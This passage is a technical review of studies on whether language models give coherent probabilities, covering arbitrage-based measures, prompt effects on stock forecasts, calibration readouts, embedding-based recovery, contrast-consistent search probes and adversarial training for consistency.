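The three probabilities in the published example are exactly 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model, presumably GPT-OSS-120B, seems to have counted how many of the 60 returns fell in each range. It must have miscounted at least once, because 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. If GPT-OSS-120B usually answers this way, its coherence may show little more than careful counting, since frequencies from a single list always satisfy the axioms of probability. Past frequencies may also be decent forecasts of these returns, so counting could make a model both coherent and accurate, which would contribute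 to the correlation. One example can't establish this, but other results fit it. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day two, five or ten years ahead, where recent frequencies are a less obvious answer, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit rose to between 0.007 and 0.008.

Adding questions that connect two stocks or two days also increased the profit. Adding events can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were related. In the linked sets, some of the joint events made up a single event, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability, an extra constraint that the other sets lacked. The profit was higher for the linked sets by 0.001 with two stocks and by 0.002 with two days.

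### Changes to the prompt and the procedure

Andrews and Sarkar then kept the 14 one-day events and changed one condition at a time, using only GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Guaranteed profit compared with the original procedure |
|---|---|
| The prompt lists how many of the 60 returns fell in each range | Lower |
| The prompt tells the model to count the returns itself and then apply judgment | Much higher |
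| The prompt names the company | Slightly higher |
| The prompt names the company and adds a news headline about it | Much higher |
| One query asks about an event and its complement | Lower |
| One query asks about two events, neither of which contains the other | Higher |
| One query asks about all 14 events | Almost zero |
| The evaluator averages up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
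| The prompt includes an irrelevant remark by the user | Higher for most remarks |

The first two rows show different results, although both direct the model to the same frequencies. A list of correct counts gives every session the same coherent starting point, while an instruction to apply judgment encourages the model to make a separate adjustment in each session, with nothing to make the 14 adjustments consistent with one another.

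A headline probably does harm in the same way. More information can improve each forecast while making the forecasts less consistent with each other. Suppose good news leads the model to raise the probability of a return of 1 or more from 0.15 to 0.25. In another session, the model lowers the probability of the complement from 0.85 to only 0.80. Both changes are in the right direction, and both forecasts may have improved, but their sum has risen from 1 to 1.05.

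Averaging helped little because the answers varied little between passes. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five passes to 95% of the questions. Averaging removes variation between passes, but it doesn't correct a stable disagreement between a question and its opposite. If a model answers 0.15 to a question and 0.87 to its opposite on every pass, the averages still sum to 1.02, however many passes are run.

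### Separate and joint questions

When a query contains both an event and its complement, the model can estimate one probability and subtract it from 1 to get the other. Subtraction alone may not bring the profit to zero, because four of the 11 equations connect different pairs. When all 14 events were in one query, the model could adjust all the answers together, and the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. Seeing a second question was not enough to improve coherence, since answers were less coherent when a query combined events that were neither complementary nor nested than when the events were in separate sessions.

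The near-zero profit shows that GPT-OSS-120B can fill in a consistent table, but not that its answers are consistent when users ask the questions separately. For example, one user might ask whether a bill will pass and receive 0.7, while another asks whether it will not pass and receives 0.6. These forecasts conflict because they add up to 1.3, but an evaluator who puts both questions in one prompt might receive 0.7 and 0.3 and find nothing wrong.

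Matta and colleagues argue that answers from separate sessions should still be consistent, because the questions concern the same world. A person who is asked about rain in one conversation and about rain and cold together in another must not give the second a higher probability than the first. This argument holds as long as both conversations supply the same information. If one includes a news report that the other lacks, two different probabilities can both be reasonable.

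### Remarks that should not matter

In seven versions of the prompt, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. At least six of the notes significantly increased the guaranteed profit, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note giving the user's "gut" estimate of around 70% and a note saying the user felt optimistic. Notes about being scared, having savings in the company, a phone battery at 70% and drinking coffee produced smaller increases.

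Even a weak pull towards 70% would produce such an effect. If the model gives the remark weight w, its answers to a pair become (1 − w)p + 0.7w and (1 − w)(1 − p) + 0.7w, where p is its original probability for the event. Their sum is 1 + 0.4w. A weight of only 5% makes the sum 1.02, which guarantees a profit of 0.01, about five times GPT-OSS-120B's original average.

The gut feeling is somewhat relevant, however, because it puts both the event and its complement at 70%, like a market estimate that the evaluator forgets to reverse. The remark about the phone battery gives no such reason for inconsistent answers, and the remark about coffee can't act as an anchor because it contains no number. GPT-OSS-120B's answers seem to be sensitive to almost any added text.

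Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompt for only one model and tested only stock returns, so their results may not extend to other models or topics. They also note that the ranking of the 15 models might differ under other conditions.

### Scores that stay near one

The readout can matter as much as the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, made opposite errors under two readouts. Matta and colleagues compared three readouts on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers. They measured its confidence in an answer by the probability it wrote, the relative weight it put on "true", and the share of 16 replies that agreed.

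None of their checks uses a negated question, so the study contains no inverted pairs. It tests three other requirements:

- **Normalization:** the confidences in all the different answers to a question must sum to one.
- **Conjunction:** the confidence in a two-step answer must equal the product of the confidences in its steps.
- **Entailment:** the model must not be more confident about a two-step question than about its second step alone. "Where was the director of this film born?" can't be easier than the same question with the director's name supplied.

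In the table, calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Written probability | Weight on "true" | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean normalization error | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Mean conjunction error | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
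| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Discrimination | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

The written probabilities were nearly all close to one, whether the answer was right or wrong. This *saturation* explains their small conjunction error. It also reduces entailment violations, because two scores near the top of the scale have little room to be in the wrong order. Written probabilities violated entailment on 4.9% of the questions, compared with 31.0% when Matta and colleagues used the share of replies.

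Normalization exposes the saturation, because near-certain probabilities for several different answers add up to far more than one. The zero in the last column is guaranteed, because shares of 16 replies always sum to one. Matta and colleagues include these shares only as a baseline.

Some of the 31% may be chance. If a model were equally sure of the whole question and the second step, with an average of 80% of its replies agreeing on each, 16 replies to each would put them in the wrong order about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues reject sampling noise as an explanation because increasing the number of replies from 4 to 16 made paraphrases differ more, not less. That doesn't rule out noise for entailment. The conjunction error of 0.257 is harder to attribute to chance, because the standard deviation of a share based on 16 replies is at most 0.125.

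The normalization check is also flawed, because it adds up the probabilities of only the answers the model gave, and the correct answer may not be among them. In a smaller test of other models, Llama-3.2-3B seems to have got every question wrong and given every answer a probability of zero, which produced a calibration error of 0.000 and a normalization error of 1.000. Those zeros are not incoherent, since the missing probability could belong to answers the model didn't give. Missing answers can't explain the large errors in the table, where the totals exceed one, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers should never add up to more than one.

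### Lower calibration error, remaining violations

Matta and colleagues also examined changes that reduce calibration error. They compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained further on human preferences between answers. The further-trained version's calibration error was lower (0.325 versus 0.365), but its conjunction errors were 15% larger. Its discrimination also fell from 0.591 to 0.498, so its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

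Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its conjunction error from 0.244 to 0.144, but hardly changed its sensitivity to paraphrase. The claim by Matta and colleagues that such interventions leave violations of the probability axioms unchanged is therefore too strong, at least for conjunction. Their results do support the weaker claim that a lower calibration error does not guarantee coherence.

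This is expected, because a correction that preserves the order of a model's scores cannot repair a violation of entailment. Suppose a model is too confident everywhere and gives 0.9 to a two-step question and 0.8 to its second step. Halving every confidence could greatly improve calibration, but the two-step question would still wrongly score higher than its second step, at 0.45 to 0.40.

### Probabilities of words and probabilities of truth

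First-token readouts use a language model's probabilities for the next word, which don't directly measure whether a statement is true. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested how far these probabilities respect logical relations in 12 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. None of the models had the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

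In one example from Richardson and colleagues, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". The word fits, but it shares the available probability with many other words that also fit, so the number can't be the probability that a computer is not an airplane. Richardson and colleagues adjust it by increasing a word's odds when the model spreads its probability over many plausible continuations, which gives an estimate of whether the word is acceptable in that position.

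Their negation test requires a word to be acceptable in exactly one of two contexts, a statement and its negation. An example's score is the probability of this, which is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) if a and b are the adjusted probabilities and the two events are treated as independent. An example counts as a success if it scores above 0.5, the score a model would get by giving 0.5 to everything. The excess over 0.5 equals −2(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5), which is positive only when a and b lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Apart from ties, the failure rate is therefore the share of examples in which a and b lie on the same side.

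The models succeeded on only 16% to 23% of the examples, so their same-side rate was 77% to 84%. This is far worse than Qwen3.8-27B's 41.7% with the first-token readout, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues asked explicit yes/no questions about a text. The test here counts a word as a contradiction if people would rarely write it in either sentence, although its absence from both is weak evidence of what the model treats as true.

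Another result from the study supports the same conclusion. If a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal, so "mammal" should be at least as probable as "dog". On average, the smallest of the four Gemma models gave the broader word 0.17 more probability than the narrower one, but the largest gave it 0.24 less. The largest model may just be better at predicting text, since people more often call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal. Richardson and colleagues likewise warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

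Easy tests can also make a model look better than it is. A rule of the form "if A and B, then C" fails in only one of the eight combinations of true and false, so a model with no knowledge satisfies it with probability 0.875. Richardson and colleagues subtract this baseline. Subtracting such a baseline would also help with any set of tests that mixes inverted pairs with less strict checks.

### How stated probabilities respond to evidence

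If a stated probability expresses a belief, relevant evidence should change it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, then asked again in a new session with an added fact. Annotators had already marked whether each fact made the statement more or less likely. In all 15 combinations of model and settings, the probabilities moved in the marked direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average.

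The same fact had less effect when the prompt introduced it with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". The difference was 2 to 9 points in the 13 combinations where it was statistically significant. A smaller effect is reasonable, because hearsay deserves less trust. But in the seven combinations for which Jhang gives the figures, more answers also moved in the wrong direction with the hearsay wording, which lower trust doesn't explain.

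Jhang also replaced the single probability with five weighted estimates and used their average as the answer. This reduced saturation in every combination, but it often had drawbacks.

| Model | Answers of at most 5% or at least 95%: single, then five estimates | Average movement in points: single, then five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0%, 4.9% | 20.0, 6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2%, 14.4% | 25.3, 22.8 |
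| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0%, 17.5% | 22.0, 22.5 |

OLMo-2-7B's answers became less extreme but also much less responsive to the evidence. An inverted pair might not reveal this shift towards one half. Jhang didn't test any pairs, and the annotations show only which way a probability should have moved, not how far.

The study also shows that how much averaging helps depends on the task. When Jhang repeated a prompt that asked for a single probability, the answer changed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-OSS-120B repeated 95% of its forecasts exactly in the stock study, but here its measured response to the evidence changed by 5.9 points between two runs. The two studies ran the model under different settings, but the task probably matters too, since a count of past returns has one correct result, unlike a judgment about an everyday scene.

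### Stated probabilities and decisions

A belief should also guide action. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how probable it was that a patient had a condition. In a separate session, they asked whether the models would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

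The main test compares how often a model diagnoses the disease in sick and healthy patients to whom it gives the same probability, such as 30%. If its decisions depend only on that number and unrelated randomness, it should diagnose the sick patients no more often than the healthy ones. If it diagnoses the sick ones more often, its decisions reflect information about the disease that the 30% leaves out. The test doesn't require any assumption about how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm.

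A statistical test found such a link in all 16 combinations of model and task, but its practical size varied widely. Knowing who was really ill improved predictions of the model's decisions by 22.8% for DeepSeek-R1 on fever, but by only 0.2% for GPT-5 with high reasoning on diabetes. Some of the link could arise because a patient's age, for example, affects a model's decisions for reasons other than the risk of disease. After Yamin and colleagues took the patients' characteristics into account, a significant improvement remained in 12 of the 16 combinations, although in one of the 12 it was only 0.01%.

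These violations don't prove that the decisions and the stated probabilities come from different beliefs. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5's stated probabilities for the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.1 between repetitions. Suppose the model's underlying estimates for two patients are 0.6 and 0.4, but random variation makes it report 0.5 for both. Its decisions could still distinguish the patients, and the test would then detect information missing from the reported probabilities, even though the decisions and reports came from the same underlying estimates and the error arose only in reporting them.

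A second test checked that a model did not become less likely to diagnose a condition, rather than rule it out, as its stated probability of the condition rose. Most models passed, and GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations in any comparison. Most failures involved the option to defer.

Yamin and colleagues also checked coherence directly by comparing each stated probability with the weighted average of the model's probabilities for subgroups of patients. No model was consistently the best, and models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities were not reliably more coherent. The study can't show whether inverted pairs would fail across separate sessions, because the prompt asked for the probabilities of "no" and "yes" in the same reply.

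Passing the decision test doesn't show that a model has beliefs either. A model that made random decisions and reported random numbers would pass, because nothing about the patients would influence its choices. But the test can detect a fault that inverted pairs miss. If a model answers 0.5 to both questions for every patient but diagnoses mostly those who are ill, its decisions depend on information missing from its stated probabilities.

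## Attempts to make the two answers agree

A repair forces the two answers in an inverted pair to agree, and its effect on accuracy gives a clue to why they disagreed. If accuracy improves, one answer helped to correct the other. If accuracy stays the same or falls, the answers may have shared a mistake about the event, or one may have been much worse than the other.

### Combining a forecast with its opposite

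Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a system that corrects a model's forecasts before the user sees them. When a user asks a question, the system writes the opposite question, asks the model each one separately, and averages the log-odds of s and 1 − n to get the corrected forecast. For example, answers of 0.70 and 0.45 become a forecast of 0.628, almost the same as the symmetrized estimate of 0.625.

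The corrected forecasts can still conflict. If another user asks the opposite question, the system writes an opposite of that question, which may be worded differently from the original. If the model answers 0.80 to this third version, the second user receives 0.311, and the two users' forecasts sum to 0.94. To reduce this conflict, Paleka and colleagues applied the system to its own output for up to four rounds. They estimated that four rounds with all ten of their consistency checks would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tested only a few combinations, all with GPT-4o mini.

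The table shows the results for news questions after four rounds. The last row uses the rule that the probability of A must equal the weighted average of "A given B" and "A given not B", with a new related event B in each round.

| Check used for the correction | Inverted pairs that fail | Failures of the product rule for two events | Mean logarithmic measure, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
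| None | 43% | 88% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Inverted pairs | 9% | 96% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases | 44% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Inverted pairs and paraphrases | 6% | 98% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Weighted average | 53% | 87% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting the forecasts for pairs of opposite questions made them far more consistent with each other, but the forecasts became less accurate and did worse on several other checks. The share of conjunctions given a probability outside the possible range rose from 20% to 65%. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the corrections did not reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks they didn't target. That conclusion fits the experiments as a whole, but the Brier score improved slightly when the system used paraphrases or related events. The harm seems to come specifically from using the opposite questions.

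This doesn't contradict the proof that symmetrizing lowers squared error, because the proof covers the total error of both answers, while the Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions. Let B₁ be the Brier score of the answers to the original questions, B₂ the score of the forecasts implied by the opposite questions, and D the mean squared deviation of the pairs. Averaging the two forecasts gives a Brier score of

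(B₁ + B₂)/2 − D/4

This is lower than B₁ only if B₂ exceeds B₁ by less than D/2. D can't exceed the mean logarithmic measure for the pairs, which was 0.036, so averaging could help only if the forecasts from the opposite questions scored less than 0.018 worse. After one round, the Brier score had risen from 0.185 to 0.204. For averaging to cause that rise, B₂ must have been about 0.22 to 0.24, not much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 0.5. These figures are approximate because the system averages log-odds instead of probabilities.

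GPT-4o mini may have done badly on the opposite questions because it sometimes overlooked the negation. It would then give the same answer to both questions, and the correction would change both answers to exactly 0.5. The other checks partly fit this explanation. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 passes the checks for paraphrases and implication, which improved, and fails the product rules, which got worse. But such a forecaster also passes the conjunction check, which got worse, so the correction must also have raised the probabilities of conjunctions more than those of their components. Errors in the automatically written questions could have contributed too.

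Correcting inverted pairs did improve accuracy in an experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026). The experiment tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on statements about real facts such as capitals and the heights of mountains. Moving each pair of answers to the nearest coherent pair raised accuracy on statements and their negations from 52.7% to 61.2%.

If an answer counts as correct when it falls on the right side of 0.5, this correction can change accuracy only where both answers are on the same side. For example, if the answers are 0.7 and 0.6, exactly one is right. The correction changes them to 0.55 and 0.45, which are either both right or both wrong. The gain of 8.5 points means that the statement with the higher probability was the true one in at least 58.5% of these pairs. The model's conflicting answers therefore contained information about which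 statement was true, which a lean towards "yes" or "no" had hidden.

The same correction lowered accuracy on paraphrases by 3.3 points, to 46.8%. With paraphrases, it changes accuracy only when the two wordings produce answers on different sides of 0.5. It then uses the more confident answer, which was wrong slightly more often than right. The experiment covered only 412 statements in total, so this smaller change could easily be due to chance.

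### Logic problems with a third answer

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of opposite questions to correct a model's labels rather than its probabilities. Each problem gives premises and a hypothesis, which the model must label "true", "false" or "unknown". If the hypothesis is true, its negation is false, and vice versa. If the premises don't settle the question, both are unknown.

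The method starts by asking about the hypothesis and its negation separately, then proceeds as follows:

- If one answer is "true" and the other "false", it accepts them.
- If either answer is "unknown", it asks that question again and tells the model to use "unknown" only when it can name a missing premise.
- If one answer is still "unknown", it infers that answer from the other.
- If both are still "unknown", it asks for a yes/no answer on whether the premises prove the hypothesis, and does the same for the negation. It changes the label only if exactly one answer is "yes".
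- If both answers are "true" or both are "false", it asks the model to choose between the two consistent possibilities.

The team tested the method on 204 problems written in formal logic, where a program can add an unambiguous "not".

| | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, full method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one question | Claude Sonnet 4.5, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
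| "Unknown" where the premises settle the answer | 41.5% | 36.3% | 72.6% | 53.3% |
| "True" or "false" where they don't | 8 problems | 8 problems | 13 problems | 21 problems |
| Average number of calls to the model | 1 | 4.36 | 1 | 4.91 |

Accuracy rose by 4.4 points for GPT-5.2 (95% interval 1.5 to 7.4) and by 6.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.4 to 10.3). Both models answered without writing out any reasoning, which probably explains the low starting scores.

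Resolving contradictions probably didn't produce these gains. The method makes six calls only when the model has answered "unknown" to both questions twice, which happened in 54% of the problems for GPT-5.2 and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In most cases, then, the method was challenging original answers that were already consistent but uninformative, equivalent to answering 0.5 to both questions. The team also didn't compare the method with asking the original question four or five times and taking the most common answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls alone.

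### Recovering probabilities from a model's embeddings

A model's internal activity may contain coherent probabilities that the model loses when it writes a number. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tested this idea with dice, because the correct probabilities can be calculated. One pair of questions asked for the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die and the probability of rolling any other number. Other pairs concerned the sum of several rolls. The researchers used 1,728 pairs for training and 480 pairs with different combinations of dice for testing.

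The main model was Gemma-2-9b-instruct. The researchers asked it for an intuitive probability in separate prompts and recorded its *embedding* of each question, the long list of numbers it computes at the last token before it answers.

They then trained a separate network, a *variational autoencoder*, to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild the embedding from them. In a second training step, the sign of the first number was reversed, the other nine were left unchanged, and the network had to produce the embedding of the opposite question. The first number therefore had to represent something that reverses when the event is replaced by its complement, while the others could represent what the two questions share, such as the number of dice.

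The researchers interpret the first number as log-odds, which are negatives of each other for an event and its complement. The network received neither the true probabilities nor the model's written answers. Its two probabilities can still add up to slightly more or less than one, because it processes the two embeddings separately and may not produce exactly opposite numbers.

These are the results for the test questions.

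| Method | Mean absolute deviation | Correlation with true probabilities | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Written answers, rescaled to sum to one | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Both questions in one prompt, with reasoning allowed | About 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the written ones but no more accurate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the deviation fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on the training questions, while the mean squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model may lose critical information when it writes a probability. The improved coherence supports this, but if the lost information concerned the dice, recovering it should also have improved accuracy.

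Rescaling didn't improve accuracy either, but a different correction would have. Rescaling divides each answer by the sum of the two, which exaggerates the difference between them when the sum is less than 1. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the model answers 0.1 and 0.3, rescaling gives 0.25 and 0.75, and the total squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.405. Projection instead shifts both answers by the same amount so that they sum to 1. This gives 0.4 and 0.6 and halves the error to 0.18. Projection always reduces the average squared error per answer by a quarter of the mean squared deviation of the sum from 1. Since the mean absolute deviation was 0.137, the reduction would have been at least 0.0047, lowering the written answers' error from 0.093 to about 0.088 or less.

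The best results came from a side experiment in which the prompt included both the event and its complement, and Gemma could reason before answering. The two probabilities summed to very close to 1, as GPT-5's did on the election questions. The higher accuracy may come mostly from reasoning, because dice probabilities can be worked out step by step, but the experiment changed both conditions at once, so it can't separate their effects.

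The recovered number may also not represent probability alone. Rolling a particular number is usually unlikely, and rolling a number other than that one is usually likely. A number that only indicated whether the question contained the words "other than" would therefore reverse between the two questions and correlate with the true probabilities. The method also does not determine which sign means "likely". When the researchers used embeddings from earlier layers of Gemma, the recovered probabilities were negatively correlated with the true ones, so they were closer to the probabilities of the complements.

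### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) first used complementarity to look inside a model, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out, without labelling any statements as true or false, whether a model represents a statement as true even when it writes something false. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, completes each yes/no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then records the model's internal activity for each text and trains a probe to turn that activity into a probability that the text is true.

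If p is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and n its output for the "No" text, training minimizes the average of

(p + n − 1)² + min(p, n)²

The first term is the squared signed deviation. On its own, it would let the probe answer 0.5 to every question. The second term penalizes the smaller of the two outputs, which pushes one of them towards zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. The probe's final answer to a question is the symmetrized estimate, (p + 1 − n)/2.

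Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from the activity for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes the constant difference between the two endings. Otherwise, the probe could reach zero loss by giving 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No", without using any information about the content of the questions.

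Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after adjusting for their preference for one label. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

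Swapping the two outputs leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the direction that gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some correct answers, though they also describe a way to avoid this requirement by using conjunctions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that this ambiguity goes much further. A probe could track any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words. It could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the question is long, and the reverse when it is short. The outputs would always sum to one and always be certain, so the loss would be zero, although the probe measures only length. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that one can make any probe sort the questions in any chosen way, without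 changing a symmetrized version of the loss, by replacing both outputs with their complements wherever the probe disagrees with that sorting.

As with inverted pairs, a rule about the sum can't show whether either answer is true. The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether training could produce a probe that tracks an irrelevant feature. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many training runs it separated the two words perfectly instead.

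In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a reviewer called Alice, and the probe learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views but not her opinion of each text. Almost half the probes learned to predict her answers on the texts where her views applied.

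Simpler methods made the same mistakes and did nearly as well under normal conditions. One standard technique finds the direction in which the differences between the paired texts vary most. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons's calculation, based on the original results, that this technique is about 97% to 98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. Most of the effectiveness of contrast-consistent search therefore seems to come from pairing the texts, and little from requiring the outputs to sum to one.

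*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) agrees with this diagnosis. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, which is between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference is not necessarily truth, although the original method assumed it was. An evaluator who knew about the distraction could also subtract separate averages for the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts. This is harder when the distraction is unknown, and it would remove the truth too if one group happened to contain only true statements.

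The objection does not make the original accuracy figures wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the probes classified reviews well with ordinary prompts, so something closely related to the correct answer is often prominent in a model's activity, but a low loss does not establish that a probe has found it.

### Training against a bettor

Another approach is to train the model to give coherent probabilities, rather than correct its answers or search for better ones inside it. In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2023, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson trained models on artificial texts. Dragonevskiy adds an opponent, a program that finds the bets that would guarantee the largest profit against the model's answers during training. The model receives a penalty proportional to that profit. For an inverted pair, the profit is half the absolute deviation. The program also bets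 on differences between answers to the same question in two formats, a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false one.

In the first attempt with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median profit on new inverted pairs fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a version trained only on facts. But in two of the four runs, the model achieved this coherence with answers that no longer tracked the truth, and it did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse: answers of 0.5 to everything, and extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

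To prevent this, Dragonevskiy added a *calibration anchor*, a squared-error penalty on statements whose truth is known and on their negations. A separate experiment used the anchor without the bettor.

| Training | Median profit on inverted pairs | Mean profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, anchor and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

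The full method reduced the profit on inverted pairs by a factor of 193 compared with training on facts alone. The anchor alone accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and adding the bettor gives a further factor of 80. In absolute terms, however, the anchor accounts for nearly 60% of the reduction in median profit (0.164 out of about 0.28). That makes sense because a model that learns to give a true statement 1 and its negation 0 also learns complementarity. For differences between formats, all of the improvement came from the bettor.

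Greater coherence had no clear effect on accuracy. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with the full method and 83.2% with training on facts alone, a difference well within the variation between runs. Any real gain could also have come from the anchor, which contains information about which statements are true. Training on facts alone raised accuracy from 55.3% to 83.2% but did not make the inverted pairs more coherent.

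The training mostly carried over to a new way of expressing negation. Dragonevskiy tested this on a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, by replacing the Russian for "it is not the case that" with the Russian for "it is false that". The median profit with the new wording was 0.005, compared with 0.126 without the anchor and bettor. With the familiar wording it was practically zero, so part of what the model learned was specific to that wording.

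Paleka and colleagues warned that a model might learn to satisfy a fixed list of consistency checks without becoming a better forecaster, and they suggested using an opponent that looks for new violations. Dragonevskiy tried a limited version, in which a small network chose among four genuine bets and four worthless ones that were not labelled as such. It learned to put about 75% of its stakes on the genuine ones, and the model it trained became about as coherent as one trained with the exact calculation. The network chose from a prepared list, so the experiment doesn't show that it could find violations in ordinary text.

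Dragonevskiy also gives a theoretical reason why ordinary training may leave such conflicts in place. Suppose half the authors in a collection of texts say that a bill will pass and half say that it won't, and each group tends to write in its own style. If 60% of the texts in one style come from authors who expect the bill to pass, a perfect predictor of text gives "pass" a probability of 0.6 in that style and 0.4 in the other, no matter how much data it is trained on.

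The same could happen with inverted pairs. If people who expect the bill to pass tend to write about whether it will pass, and those who expect it to fail write about whether it won't, a perfect predictor could answer 0.6 to both questions. The sum of 1.2 would then reflect accurate predictions about authors rather than confusion about the bill. Dragonevskiy argues that a user's choice of wording is not evidence of whether the bill will pass, so a model that people use for advice should give answers that sum to 1.

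### Coherence through overconfidence

Before the training experiments, Dragonevskiy measured coherence in several untrained models. Across four kinds of related questions, including inverted pairs, the median profit was 0.024 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model seemed almost perfectly coherent, but nearly all its answers were close to 0 or 1. Some of the questions were about invented people and objects, for which the honest answer was 0.5.

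Near-certain answers make many consistency checks easy to pass, as Matta and colleagues' results also showed, but when such answers conflict, they differ widely. For negations and paraphrases combined, the 7-billion-parameter model's median profit was 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. The maximum is 0.5, so many of its related answers contradicted each other almost completely. The median was zero on capitals and people's ages.

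Dragonevskiy calls this pattern "confident degeneration" and concludes that some of the apparent improvement with size comes from overconfidence. The pattern may be specific to how developers trained this family of models. SmolLM3-3B, from another family, was much less confident about invented content than about real facts.

All these results come from one researcher's tests of models with at most 7 billion parameters, mostly on sentences built from templates. Other experts have not reviewed the work, and Dragonevskiy kept the success criteria in dated files instead of an outside registry. In one discarded run, the readout reversed the model's recorded answers because a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". A check that most of the probability fell on the permitted answers did not detect the error, but the comparison between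 question formats did.
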